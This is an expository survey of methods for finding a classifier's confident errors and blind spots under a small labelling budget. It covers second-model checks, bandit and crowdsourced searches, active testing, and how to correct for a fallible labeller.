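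Checking whether a model's answers vary cannot reveal self-consistent errors, in which the model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer. The check had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent ones. The definition of self-consistent errors nearly guarantees that result, but the model's token probabilities did little better, with an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.63.

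Tan and colleagues found that a second model helped detect the first one's errors. When the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 made a self-consistent error, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of cases. They therefore ran the first model's answers through the second and trained a small network, called a probe, to recognise errors from the second model's internal values. On science questions answered by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a probe of that model's own internal values had an AUROC of 0.825. A probe of the larger Llama model reached 0.874 without access to the Qwen model's internal values, and even probes of two 3-billion-parameter models reached 0.81.

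A user could apply the last two kinds of probe to a black-box model's stored answers by running those answers through an open model. But training a probe requires answers already labeled right or wrong, and those labels come out of the same budget as the search for errors.

*Verify when Uncertain* (2025) presents a check that needs only text. It compares several answers from one model with answers from a second, and the comparison remained informative even when the second model was weaker. According to Gorbett and Jana, the full procedure saves money by consulting the second model only when the first model's answers look uncertain. A user looking for self-consistent errors would have to drop that shortcut, because it skips answers that look certain.

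### What if both models make the same mistake?

Disagreement between two models can't reveal an error they both make. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even from different companies. Disagreement could therefore become a weaker signal as models improve.

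This is compatible with the 9.6% overlap that Tan and colleagues found. If the second model is also wrong on 16% of the inputs the first model gets wrong, and picks the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, the overlap is 9.6%. For the user, it matters how often the second model is wrong on the same inputs, as well as how similar the two models' wrong answers are.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher figure, with models that failed on the same question choosing the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The paper concludes that agreement between models cannot make answers more reliable.

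Those results are less discouraging for a search than for a vote, because in a search the oracle decides which model is right. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. The best model was wrong on 9.5%, and some other model gave the right answer on at least 83% of those errors (7.9 of the 9.5 percentage points). But the 14 other models will also contradict many of the best model's correct answers, so the user needs to know how many disagreements there are before relying on them.

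### Distance to trusted examples

A small set of examples with known labels can also provide a signal. *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models such as CLIP, which classify a photo by comparing it with short descriptions such as "a photo of a dog". Its method, TrustVLM, uses a separate image network to compute the average features of 16 labelled photos from each class. The new confidence score is the model's own score plus the similarity between the photo and the average for its predicted class. A white dog that the model classifies as a cat should get a low similarity if its features from the second network differ from those of cats.

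Across 17 datasets, this method improved AUROC by up to 9.14 percentage points over earlier scores. The user needs the photos and the model's labels and scores, but not its internal values. The method also needs 16 labelled examples per class, so two classes take 32 of a budget of 50 labels, and 1,000 classes take 16,000. These examples must be representative. If all the labelled cats are white and the second network is also sensitive to colour, a white dog may still look like a cat to it.

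TrustVLM measures similarity to the predicted class, which matters because scores that ignore the prediction can miss confident errors. The outlier methods that Lakkaraju and colleagues tested looked for inputs far from the training data as a whole, and they did poorly. *Decodable but Not Accessible* (2026) reports that distance-based scores failed on photos of skin lesions. Two of the scores it audited measure the distance to the nearest class or to nearby training photos of any class. Neither depends on the predicted class, so a misclassified lesion can look familiar if it clearly resembles its true class.

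### Finding groups of errors with few labels

After finding some errors, a user may want to find others of the same kind. An error slice is a group of similar inputs on which a model does badly. It is close to a blind spot, but the model's confidence need not be high. Most methods for finding slices start with a labelled dataset. For example, *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) requires a slice's average loss to exceed the overall average by a set amount, and its method needs a separate labelled validation set to find one.

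*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) reduces a different kind of labelling effort. In its example, GPT-5 wrongly answered that Montreal is further north than London and that a person moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go south. The model may be associating cold places with the north. In active slice discovery, a person labels whether other cases belong to the same group as these errors, and a small model learns from those labels to recognise members of the group.

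The experiment used online comments from a toxic-language dataset, with features taken from inside Llama 3.1. Requesting labels for the comments whose group membership was least certain worked better than choosing comments at random or using methods designed for variety. For a group called "disagree", based on readers' reactions, the best model reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 of the 12,504 available membership labels. A simpler model with the same features needed 3,500 labels to reach 81.0%.

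These figures don't show that 250 labels are enough to find a blind spot, because the method assumes that the user already knows the true label of every comment, which a user with an unlabelled pool does not. The groups were also defined in advance, and the test measured how well the model recognised their members, not how many of the classifier's errors it found. The method could still help after a search. A user who has found a few white dogs could use it to identify other photos of white animals and then query those. This would require features from any suitable open model, but no access to the classifier's internals.

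### Searching for failures that have no confidence score

An agent, which is a language model that carries out tasks with tools, may not return a confidence score. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) instead uses a bandit that predicts failure from features of the task description, such as whether the task involves a payment. The bandit updates its predictions after each trial. It weights failures by the harm they would do, from 1 for a request for information to 5 for an action that cannot be undone.

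They tested it on 824 recorded trials in which GPT-4o, an older model, attempted 70 airline-booking tasks. The table shows the harm-weighted failures found in 50 trials, as a share of what someone who knew every outcome could have found.

| Method | Share found |
|---|---|
| Equal numbers of trials per task | 24.9% |
| Mostly the tasks with the highest failure rate so far | 66.5% |
| The same, weighted by harm | 82.1% |
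| Bandit with harm weights and task features | 86.1% |

Most of the improvement came from learning from earlier failures and weighting them by harm, and the task features added little. With 700 trials, even equal allocation found 81%. The method needs only the task descriptions and the ability to rerun the agent.

However, the score counts every repeated failure of the same task in full. Each task had between 6 and 17 recorded trials, so a search could score very well by repeatedly running a few unreliable tasks. To avoid this, *ProbeLLM* alternates between searching for new topics and exploring around failures it has already found. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* uses results from a stand-in that takes fewer resources to run to choose scenarios for real trials of the system under test. The stand-in provides another form of second opinion, which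 is useful only if it fails in some of the same places as that system.

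## What do people find when they look for the errors themselves?

All the searches described so far choose from a pool of inputs the user already has. If the pool contains no white dogs, no search of it will reveal that the classifier mislabels them as cats. The alternative is to ask people for inputs they expect to fool the classifier. Someone who thinks of white dogs can find a photo of one online, even if the pool has none.

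Finding or writing an input that fools a classifier can take minutes, while labelling a photo takes seconds. The results are also a poor guide to how common the errors are. If a user checks 200 random photos from the pool and finds 10 errors, the pool's error rate is probably around 5%. But if people send in 200 photos and 50 fool the classifier, the 25% only measures how good those people were at fooling it, and white dogs could still be one in ten of the pool's photos or one in a million.

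### Paying people to beat a web-page filter

Attenberg and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to look for errors in two web-page filters, one for hate speech and one for adult content. Workers submitted the addresses of pages they thought a filter would get wrong, and trusted reviewers labelled the pages. A worker earned one cent for every five pages, plus a bonus of up to 50 cents for each page the filter had misclassified.

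The design went through four versions. In the first, workers waited from a few minutes to a few hours for reviewers, so they couldn't tell whether they were playing well. The second version immediately showed the filter's classification and gave provisional points, which became cash after review. Workers then mostly submitted harmless pages that the filter had flagged as hateful, because these are much easier to find than hateful pages it had classified as harmless. Some also cheated by submitting random pages and always claiming that the filter was wrong.

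The third version split the job into two tasks, one for each direction of error, which amounts to choosing a critical class. In the task of finding hateful pages that the filter had missed, the system could immediately reject any page the filter clearly recognised as hateful.

In the fourth version, the bonus for a misclassified page now rose with the filter's confidence, up to the full 50 cents near 100%. A page that the filter classified correctly but with low confidence, such as 60%, also earned a small bonus.

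This rule rewards confident errors but not new ones, so it has the same weakness as a utility that simply counts errors.

For comparison, reviewers checked a sample with equal numbers of pages from each band of confidence scores. Reviewers find more errors in such a sample than in a simple random sample because it contains more low-confidence pages.

| Filter | Errors in the sample | Errors among workers' submissions |
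|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 16% | Over 25% |
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |

These percentages don't measure effort, because the workers' figures count only the pages they chose to submit. A worker might have looked at 20 pages for each one submitted. Since the workers saw the filter's classification first, it is surprising that about three-quarters of their submissions were not errors. Some of these were probably correct but uncertain predictions, which also earned a small payment. Others may have been attempts to cheat or honest disagreements with the reviewers.

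The severity of the errors is better evidence for the method. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the filter had classified the page as harmless with 100% confidence, while most errors in the sample were near the decision boundary. If the same fraction applies to the hate-speech filter alone, about 7% of submissions (0.27 × 0.25) were errors of this kind, or one for about every 15 submissions that reviewers labeled.

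To look for patterns, Attenberg's group trained one model to separate the filter's false positives from its false negatives among the errors that workers had found, and another to do the same among the errors from the sample. Each model did well on errors from its own source and badly on errors from the other. The group concluded that the workers had reached areas that sampling had not explored. But the sample's errors were mostly ambiguous pages, so the result may show only that ambiguous pages differ from clear-cut ones. Comparing the workers' confident errors with confident errors from a random sample would have been more informative, although finding enough of the latter would have taken a huge number of labels.

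Attenberg and colleagues neither list nor count the kinds of page the workers found, so readers can't calculate the cost per blind spot. But they mention real web pages that express hatred of dwarves and of data miners. A developer collecting training examples would probably not think of either, which is a good reason to ask many people.

Google ran a contest instead of paying per error. Aroyo and Paritosh describe the contest, CATS4ML ("Crowdsourcing Adverse Test Sets for Machine Learning"), which was open until 30 April 2021. Participants searched Open Images, a public photo collection, for photos that image classifiers would get wrong on 24 chosen labels. They earned points when human raters disagreed with the average score of several models. The photos had to be unaltered because the organisers wanted errors that could occur in everyday use.

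Averaging over several models favours errors that the models share. Comparing two models can't reveal these errors, so a contest like this could be an important way to find them. But a user's own classifier may not make the same mistakes. Aroyo and Paritosh announced the rules while the contest was running, and their account has no results to compare with those of the web-page filters.

### Contradicting a rule

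In *Beat the Machine*, workers had to guess what the filter based its decisions on. *Contradict the Machine* (Vandenhof and Law, 2019) gives workers short rules as hints. To produce them, a program builds a decision tree that separates the confident predictions of the critical class from all other predictions. Each branch of the tree becomes a rule, and no input falls under more than one. If the critical class is "positive film review", a rule might be that a review is positive if it contains "best" and does not contain "bad".

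A worker then sees a rule and a review from the pool that fits it. If the review is really negative, the worker says so, and the search has found an error that was already in the pool. If the review is positive, the worker tries to rewrite it as a negative one that still fits the rule. For example, "The best film of the year" might become "The best part was leaving". If the classifier confidently calls the new sentence positive, that also counts as an error. A worker who can't think of a suitable change rejects the task.

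A bandit algorithm picks the rule. For each rule, it tracks how often the reviews were already misclassified, how often rewritten reviews fooled the classifier, and how often workers gave up. It uses Thompson sampling, drawing a plausible success rate for each rule from the results so far and choosing the rule with the highest draw. Draws for rules with few results vary widely, so those rules are still chosen occasionally. Finding an error is worth 1, minus a fixed amount that depends on what the worker did.

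Vandenhof and Law tested this with paid workers on film reviews, Amazon food reviews and text messages that might be spam. The classifiers were logistic regressions that used only the words in each text, and their training data lacked a cluster of examples. The table compares the method with the bandit algorithm of Lakkaraju and colleagues.

| Data | Size | Gain in total utility |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 10,000 | 67.5% |
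| Food reviews | 500,000 | 32.1% |
| Text messages | 5,000 | 68.5% |

The new bandit seems to have contributed little to these gains, because choosing the rules at random worked about as well. The rules themselves mattered more, since results on the food reviews and text messages were much worse when workers saw no rule and only had to change the true label. The exception was the film reviews, where the rules imitated the classifier badly. About four in ten of the film reviews that fitted a rule did not get a confident "positive" from the classifier (a precision of 60.7%).

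Part of the gain comes from the set-up. When a worker sees a correct prediction, the new method lets them try to produce an error by rewriting the example, whereas with the older bandit the query is used up. Rewriting also takes longer than labelling. The utility subtracts a penalty for each action, so the size of the advantage depends on the penalties Vandenhof and Law chose.

The classifiers were also easy to fool. A model based only on which words a review contains ignores their order, so it is unlikely to classify "The best part was leaving" correctly. A modern language model would probably classify that sentence correctly, and workers would have to find subtler tricks. And a sentence that a worker wrote to fool the classifier may be unlike anything its real users will send.

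### Turning descriptions into candidates

Someone who has found three misclassified white dogs can describe them as "white dogs", and that description also applies to photos that nobody has checked. Liu, Guerra and colleagues (2020) use such descriptions in *Towards Hybrid Human-AI Workflows for Unknown Unknown Detection*. People identify patterns among the errors, and these patterns are used to train a second classifier that looks for more errors of the same kinds. This makes better use of each human discovery than paying people to find similar errors one at a time. Running the second classifier over a pool would also give a rough estimate of how common each kind is, though someone would have to check a sample of its picks.

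Han, Dong and Demartini (2021) object in *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets* that people find it hard to define such patterns in complicated photos. They propose asking people only to describe what each photo shows. In their opening example, a classifier trained on zebras, birds and trains labels an airplane "bird" with a confidence of 0.999. The classifier's features may place this photo close to photos of birds in the sky, but people's captions should place it close to other airplanes.

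To find this kind of discrepancy, the method takes each photo with a confidence of at least 0.65 and ranks the other photos by their similarity to it, once using the classifier's features and once using the nouns in the captions. It then compares the top 100 of the two lists, giving the most weight to the highest ranks. The 100 photos whose two lists agree least are the candidates. After each round, the classifier retrains on them and the search starts again.

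Han and colleagues used photos of six kinds of object. The initial training set had only birds, zebras and trains, while the test set also had airplanes, giraffes and clocks. In the first round, 55 of the 100 candidates came from the three missing classes. Those classes made up 51% of the test photos, so 100 photos picked at random from the whole test set would have included about as many. The proportion may have been lower among the confident predictions that the method chose from, but Han and colleagues don't report it. Over more rounds, the method found more errors than the bandit and coverage searches.

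That comparison counts only the photos each method selected and leaves out the cost of the captions. Han and colleagues simulated the crowd with existing captions, five per photo. For a test set of about 1,000 photos, a user without captions would have to pay for about 5,000 before getting the first candidate.

The captions also make most of the search unnecessary. Han and colleagues take each candidate's true label to be the object its captions mention most. A user who has captions for the whole test set could label every photo this way, compare those labels with the classifier's and find most of the errors. Using a model to write the captions would make the method practical, but the method would then be another way of comparing two models.

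### What should the classifier have looked at?

In *What Should You Know?*, Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues (2022) use people to explain errors as well as find them. In one of their examples, a classifier calls a kitchen a conference room. A saliency map, which marks the parts of a photo that most influenced the prediction, highlights a chair and the ceiling. A person can add that the classifier should have relied on the oven, the sink and the microwave.

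The method, Scalpel-HS, divides the photos into regions of similar content and picks one representative photo from each. One group of workers lists the objects a person would need to see to recognise the room. A second group names the objects highlighted in the saliency map. Comparing the two lists gives a short explanation, such as "kitchen taken for a conference room because the oven was missed". The method then flags other confident predictions in the same region as probable errors with the same cause.

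To test the explanations, Sharifi Noorian and colleagues planted nine causes of error by removing training photos. If beds appear only in photos of bedrooms, for example, the classifier may call any room with a bed a bedroom. The table shows the results for one network, ResNet, on Places, a large collection of scenes.

| What the training photos showed | Errors | Share found | Share of flagged photos that were such errors |
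|---|---|---|---|
| Beds only in bedrooms | 618 | 63% | 94% |
| People only in kindergartens | 488 | 59% | 90% |
| No wine glasses in dining rooms | 162 | 62% | 72% |
| No sofas in living rooms | 98 | 100% | 100% |
| No sinks in bathrooms | 60 | 50% | 28% |
| No boys wearing shirts in kindergartens | 47 | 15% | 10% |
| No ovens in kitchens | 45 | 38% | 53% |
| No women at tables in conference rooms | 16 | 25% | 9% |
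| Chairs only in conference rooms | 9 | 11% | 16% |

The method did well when a cause produced many errors and involved a single object. It did badly on the two causes that involved a relation (a woman at a table and a boy wearing a shirt). It also explained some errors that nobody had planted, such as the classifier mistaking hospital rooms for bathrooms because they had a sink and a counter.

Each of the two tasks in this study used 300 workers, who earned $1.15 each, so one pass through both tasks cost $690. That is roughly $77 for each of the nine planted blind spots, or $115 if we count only the six for which the method found at least a third of the errors. Natural blind spots might cost more to find, because the planted ones involved common objects that workers could easily name.

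Much of the $690 may have been unnecessary. With 300 photos, using both groups of workers improved precision (the share of flagged photos that were errors) by 26% and recall (the share of errors found) by 10% over using no workers. The workers who described what the classifier should know contributed only about 5% to each measure, although they cost as much as the others. Sharifi Noorian and colleagues report that these descriptions help precision most when the budget is small.

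Scalpel-HS's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 31% higher than the bandit's. But on one set of errors the bandit had the higher recall, finding 63% of them to Scalpel-HS's 53%, which contradicts their report that Scalpel-HS performed best on every measure. The comparison is also uneven, because a bandit with 300 queries can find at most 300 errors, while Scalpel-HS's score includes correctly flagged photos that no one has looked at. A user would still have to check those photos before acting on them. The user also needs access to the network's internals to produce the saliency maps, so Scalpel-HS can't be used on a black-box model.

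### Can a language model do the describing?

In *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2025) gave the same job to people and to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 language model. The errors came from BERT and Llama 2, two smaller models that the researchers had trained to classify text. A program had produced many of these errors by changing a few words or letters in the text. In one example, it changed "sad" to "dejected" in a gloomy message, and the classifier labeled the result positive with a confidence of 0.94.

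The person or language model first suggested a general reason for an error, such as trouble with less common words. The person or model then guessed at a different weakness that had not yet shown up, for example that the classifier would also have trouble with "despairing". Finally, the person or model wrote new labeled examples of both kinds, including one about despairing farmers watching their crops wither.

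These examples are candidate errors, and Lippmann and colleagues did not count how many of them fooled the classifier. Instead, they retrained the classifiers on the examples and measured how much the number of high-confidence errors fell on altered test data. A drop is only indirect evidence that the descriptions were right. The table averages the reductions over the two classifiers and two ways of altering the text.

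| Task | Examples from people | Examples from GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 43.7% | 27.7% |
| Is a film review positive? | 18.7% | 23.8% |
| Does a sentence answer a question? | 2.6% | 18.8% |
| Average | 21.7% | 23.4% |

The overall difference between the 168 participants and the language model is small, but the participants cost $1,072 in total, about 23 times as much as the model's $46.

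Lippmann and colleagues write that people tended to do better on the first two tasks because these resemble everyday activities, but their results support this only for the first task. On the third, several participants had misunderstood the task, and in one of the four tests their examples increased the number of errors by 5%. People also had some insights that the model lacked. For example, one participant realised that changing "June 15" to "John 15" had turned a date into a Bible verse.

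The study began with errors that the researchers could already identify because they had the true labels. It therefore shows that a language model can generalise from known errors about as well as paid workers can, but is weaker evidence of whether the model could find the first errors. Newer language models might do better at both. A language model may also share some of the classifier's blind spots, and would then give the examples it writes the same wrong labels as the classifier.

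### When is it worth asking people for inputs?

Suppose a label costs a, and a proportion r of the pool consists of errors. Random checking then costs a/r per error. If it costs h to find or write an input, and a proportion s of these inputs turn out to be confident errors, each error costs (a + h)/s. Asking people for inputs is cheaper when

$$r < \frac{a\,s}{a + h}.$$

If a label costs 5 cents and each page that someone supplies takes a dollar's worth of their time, each confident error costs $15 at the 7% success rate estimated above for the hate-speech filter. Asking people is then cheaper than labeling random inputs from the pool if fewer than one in 300 of those inputs is an error. If the filter misses one hateful page in every 20,000 pages, random checking costs $1,000 per missed page. But in a pool where 5% of the predictions are wrong, it costs only $1 per error, and a good search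 method should cost even less.

The formula counts errors, so a method that returns many of the same kind looks better than it is. If workers supply 100 errors that come from five blind spots, the cost is $300 per blind spot. Paying the full bonus only for the first few errors of each kind could reduce this repetition, but someone would then have to decide which errors are alike.

What to ask of people also depends on the type of data. Changing a few words in a review is easy, so asking workers to rewrite inputs suits short texts. Han and colleagues consider it unrealistic to ask people to create photos, and searching the web for suitable ones is slow. For photos, it is probably better to have people describe errors that a search has already found, though a language model may be able to do that more cheaply when the photos show ordinary subjects.

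The two approaches also work well in sequence. Once a worker sends in a misclassified white dog, the user can look for white animals in the pool and label 30 of them for $1.50. If many are misclassified dogs, the user has confirmed a blind spot and can estimate how many of the pool's errors it causes. If the pool contains no white dogs, the error matters only if the classifier is likely to receive them later, for instance because the user plans to offer the service in a new country.

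## What can the user conclude when the budget is spent?

When the search ends, the user has a list of labelled inputs, some of them errors. The share of errors on that list doesn't estimate the pool's error rate, because a search favours inputs that are likely to be wrong. Suppose a pool of 1,000 "cat" predictions contains 50 errors, of which 40 are white dogs. A search that reaches the white dogs early might find 30 errors in 100 queries, a rate of 30%, when the pool's error rate is 5%.

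Finding no errors doesn't show that the pool has none. If the white dogs have the highest confidence scores in the pool, most-uncertain search will use all 100 queries without reaching one. To draw any conclusion about the unchecked inputs, the user needs to know each input's chance of being sampled.

### What does a clean random sample show?

The simplest solution is to check inputs drawn at random from the whole pool. If a proportion r of the pool is wrong, n random draws contain no errors with a probability of about $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

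$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A user who finds no errors in 100 random draws can say with 95% confidence that the pool's error rate is below about 3%. If the true rate were higher than 2.95%, a sample of 100 would be free of errors less than 5% of the time. A pool of 1,000 could still contain about 28 errors.

The next table shows the choice for a user with 200 queries.

| Random checks | Guided queries left | Upper bound if the random checks find no errors |
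|---|---|---|
| 50 | 150 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 100 | 3.0% |
| 150 | 50 | 2.0% |
| 200 | 0 | 1.5% |

If the random checks do find errors, the bound is higher. With two errors in 100, it is about 6.2%.

The bound applies only to the pool, so it doesn't cover predictions below the threshold, predictions of other classes, or photos that arrive later from a new country. A random sample can also miss a small blind spot. If the pool contains ten white dogs, 100 random draws miss all of them about 35% of the time.

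Random checking is impractical when errors are very rare. To show that a web-page filter misses fewer than one page in 20,000, reviewers would need to check about 60,000 random pages and find no misses. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) discusses tasks with a million or more ordinary cases for each case of interest, where most methods give poor estimates or cost too much.

### Splitting the budget

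A user who wants both an estimate and a list of errors can split the queries. Suppose the user spends the first 100 on random examples and finds four errors, two of them white dogs. The estimated error rate is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 10%, so the pool probably contains between 11 and 99 errors. The user then spends the other 100 on a guided search that starts from the white dogs, and finds 25 more errors.

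The estimate stays at 4%, because only the random draws count towards it. But the user now knows that the pool has at least 29 errors, which rules out the lower part of the interval. The user has probably found most of the errors if 4% is about right, but as many as 70 could remain.

The user can instead run the guided search first and then label 100 inputs drawn at random from the 900 left over. If none of the 100 is an error, the search probably missed no more than about 25 errors. This checks the search more directly, but the search has to start without the random labels. Drawing the random sample first makes more sense for methods that are slow to find their first error, such as the facility-location search.

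### Can the guided queries count towards the estimate?

They can if the user chose them by lottery and recorded the odds. Sawade, Landwehr and colleagues (2010), in *Active Risk Estimation*, let some inputs have a higher chance of selection than others, then correct for this by weighting. If input $x_i$ had probability $q(x_i)$ of selection at each draw, and $e_i$ is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction, the estimated error rate is

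$$\hat{R} = \frac{\sum_i e_i / q(x_i)}{\sum_i 1/q(x_i)}.$$

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 photos show pale animals, and the user gives them half of the 100 draws. Each pale photo has a 0.005 chance at each draw and each of the others has a chance of about 0.00056, so the weights are 200 and 1,800. If the draws find 20 errors among 50 pale photos and one among 50 others, the estimate is

$$\frac{20 \times 200 + 1 \times 1800}{50 \times 200 + 50 \times 1800} = 5.8\%,$$

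although 21% of the checked photos were errors. The user has found more than three times as many errors as random checking would have, and still has an estimate of the rate. But the single error among the other photos accounts for 1.8 of the 5.8 percentage points. One more like it would have raised the estimate to 7.6%.

Sawade and colleagues also worked out which odds give the most precise estimate. Nobody knows the true chance of an error beforehand, so they used the classifier's own scores. With confidence $c_x$ and a predicted overall error rate of $R_\theta$, the best choice is

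$$q(x) \propto \sqrt{(1 - 2R_\theta)(1 - c_x) + R_\theta^2}.$$

If the scores predict a 5% error rate, a photo with a score of 0.70 is about five times as likely to be sampled as one with a score of 0.99. On a spam filter from 2008, 70 labels chosen this way gave about the same accuracy as 200 random ones.

This approach is unreliable for the errors a search is meant to find. Sawade and colleagues also tested naive Bayes, a simple classifier that made some of its mistakes with extreme confidence. Their method rarely selected those mistakes, and random checking gave a better estimate. The usual confidence interval is also misleading when the sample contains no errors, because the estimated variance is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 0%. If the sample was random, the user should use the 3/n bound instead.

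### Active testing

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, adapted the weights to a user who never checks the same input twice and changes the odds after each answer. They were mainly studying how selection biases the training data in active learning, but the same weights work for evaluation. If the pool has N inputs and the user makes M queries, the m-th answer gets the weight

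$$v_m = 1 + \left(\frac{1}{k_m} - 1\right)\frac{N-M}{N-m},$$

where $k_m$ is the chance that this input had of being the m-th query, divided by the chance it would have had if all the unchecked inputs were equally likely. The estimate is the average of $v_m$ times the loss, a number that measures how bad a prediction is. For the error rate, the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. With equal odds, every weight is 1. For the first of 100 queries in a pool of 1,000, an input with three times the equal chance gets a weight of 0.40, and one with a third of the equal chance gets 2.80.

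*Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) combined these weights with a surrogate, a separate model that estimates where the classifier is likely to be wrong. For the same precision, this method needed about a quarter as many labels as random checking on two collections of small images, and about half as many on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

The surrogate was important to these results. When a network trained on only 250 clothing images selected its own test images by uncertainty, the estimate was worse than with random checking. Using a group of separately trained networks raised the chance of checking most of the classifier's confident mistakes, which its own scores did not reveal. A second model helps a search in the same way.

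### Why do most searches fail the requirement?

The weights give an unbiased estimate only if every unchecked input has some chance of being the next query. Most-uncertain search, the coverage search, the facility-location search and adversarial distance all pick the top-ranked input, so the other inputs have no chance. Lakkaraju and colleagues' bandit picks the group with the highest index and then draws an input from it at random, so inputs in the other groups have no chance at that step.

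Farquhar and colleagues calculated that if the selection rule can never select some inputs, the estimate falls short on average by the total loss on those inputs divided by the size of the pool. For example, if the rule can never select the 40 white dogs in the pool of 1,000, and the classifier gets all 40 wrong, an error rate of 5% will look like 1%.

To fix this, they suggest choosing inputs with probabilities based on their rank, or picking at random some of the time. Suppose the user picks at random with a probability of 0.1 and otherwise takes the top-ranked input. The estimate is then unbiased but imprecise. About ten of 100 queries are random, and each error found among them gets a weight between 9 and 10, which adds more than nine percentage points to the estimate. An error in a top-ranked input gets a weight of at most 0.1. The user has in effect checked a random sample of only about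 ten inputs, and would do better to set aside 50 or 100 queries for that sample.

Averaging the bandit's results within each group also gives biased estimates, because the number of draws depends on the answers. Suppose half the inputs in a large group are errors, and the user makes a second draw only if the first finds one. The average is 0 half the time, 0.5 a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time, so its expected value is 0.375 instead of 0.5. Groups whose first draws happen to find few errors keep their low averages because the bandit stops drawing from them. The bandit's first pass takes one random draw from every group, so the user can get an unbiased but very rough estimate from it by weighting each answer by the size of its group.

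Inputs that people find or write themselves have no known chance of selection, so they can't enter the estimate at all.

### Does active testing work for language models?

*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation enough to use the method on large models. Its surrogate is a language model that is given a few labelled examples in its prompt and is not retrained or updated after each new label. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well for testing a model with 70 billion. On four text-classification tasks, the estimates typically had 25–50% less error than those from random checking. These were estimates of the average log loss, not the error rate. Log loss depends on the probability the model gave to the right label.

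A user runs the test only once and can't see how far off the estimate is. The paper's solution is a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the weighted answers to see how much the estimate varies. The bootstrap was fairly reliable after about 100 labels, but it has no theoretical guarantee because the answers aren't independent.

Overconfidence is still a problem. In *Generative Active Testing*, Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on medical and science questions. Selecting questions by the model's own uncertainty nearly doubled the error of the estimate compared with random selection. Their method turns the model's second-choice answer into a statement and asks the model whether it is true. They cut the error by about 40% by using those answers and limiting the influence of confident ones.

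Among answers with a confidence of at least 0.7, this signal helped only slightly in separating right answers from wrong ones. On one set of medical questions, AUROC rose from 0.687 to 0.721. A user should therefore expect the signal to help more with estimating the error rate than with finding the confident errors.

*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that weighting did not beat random checking on any of its four benchmarks, where the models wrote out answers in full. If the surrogate is confident about a question that the tested model gets wrong, that question is very unlikely to be selected but gets a huge weight if it is. A few such questions can dominate the estimate.

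One method sorts the questions into five groups by how much a smaller model's ten answers vary in meaning, then draws questions at random within each group. Groups with more expected variation get more labels. With 70 labels, this cut the squared error by up to 28% compared with random checking, and it saved 22.9% of the labels on average. The tested models included some from the GPT-5.4 series.

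The method departs only slightly from equal odds. If $p_h$ is the average agreement among the smaller model's answers in group h, the number of labels per question is proportional to $\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)} + 0.75$. The square root is never more than 0.5, so apart from rounding, no group gets more than 1.67 times as many labels per question as another. Staying this close to equal odds limits how many labels the method saves, but it prevents the huge weights. The method would suit a user searching for blind spots, who could make a few random draws in every group for the estimate and keep the guided queries separate.

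### What if the oracle is wrong?

The calculations so far assume that the oracle is always right. When classifier errors are rare, most of the apparent errors can be the oracle's own mistakes, even if it is careful. Suppose there are only two classes, 2% of confident predictions are wrong, and the oracle gives the wrong label in 3% of cases. Among 10,000 random confident predictions, 200 are real errors, and the oracle correctly identifies 194 of them. It also mislabels 294 of the 9,800 correct predictions. The user therefore sees 488 apparent errors, about 60% of which are the oracle's mistakes.

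The estimated error rate is then 4.9% instead of 2%. If the oracle's own error rate ε is known and is the same for both classes, the user can correct the observed rate:

$$r = \frac{r_{\text{observed}} - \varepsilon}{1 - 2\varepsilon}.$$

With ε = 0.03 this gives the right answer of 2%. But a user who believes the oracle is wrong only 2% of the time would get 3%, so it is important to measure ε carefully. When the oracle is wrong 3% of the time, 100 random checks of even a perfect classifier would show at least one apparent error more than 95% of the time.

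This is less of a problem when the search succeeds. If 30% of the queried inputs are real errors, fewer than 7% of the apparent errors are the oracle's mistakes. But if the oracle regularly mislabels one kind of input, such as hairless cats, the search may treat that kind as a blind spot of the classifier and keep querying it.

Asking more than one person reduces these mistakes. The table assumes that each person is wrong 3% of the time, independently of the others.

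| Procedure for 10,000 predictions | Labels needed | Real errors reported | False errors reported | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label each | 10,000 | 194 | 294 | 60% |
| Second label for apparent errors only | 10,488 | 188 | 9 | 4% |
| Three labels each, majority decides | 30,000 | 199 | 26 | 12% |

Having a second person check the apparent errors takes only 5% more labels and removes nearly all the false ones. It also loses a few real errors, because both people have to notice them. Labeling every input three times is hard to justify unless missing an error would have serious consequences.

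Having several people label the same item helps only if they make different mistakes. If the photo is blurred or the instructions are unclear, the second person may well give the same wrong answer as the first. In that case, the user needs clearer definitions or an expert.

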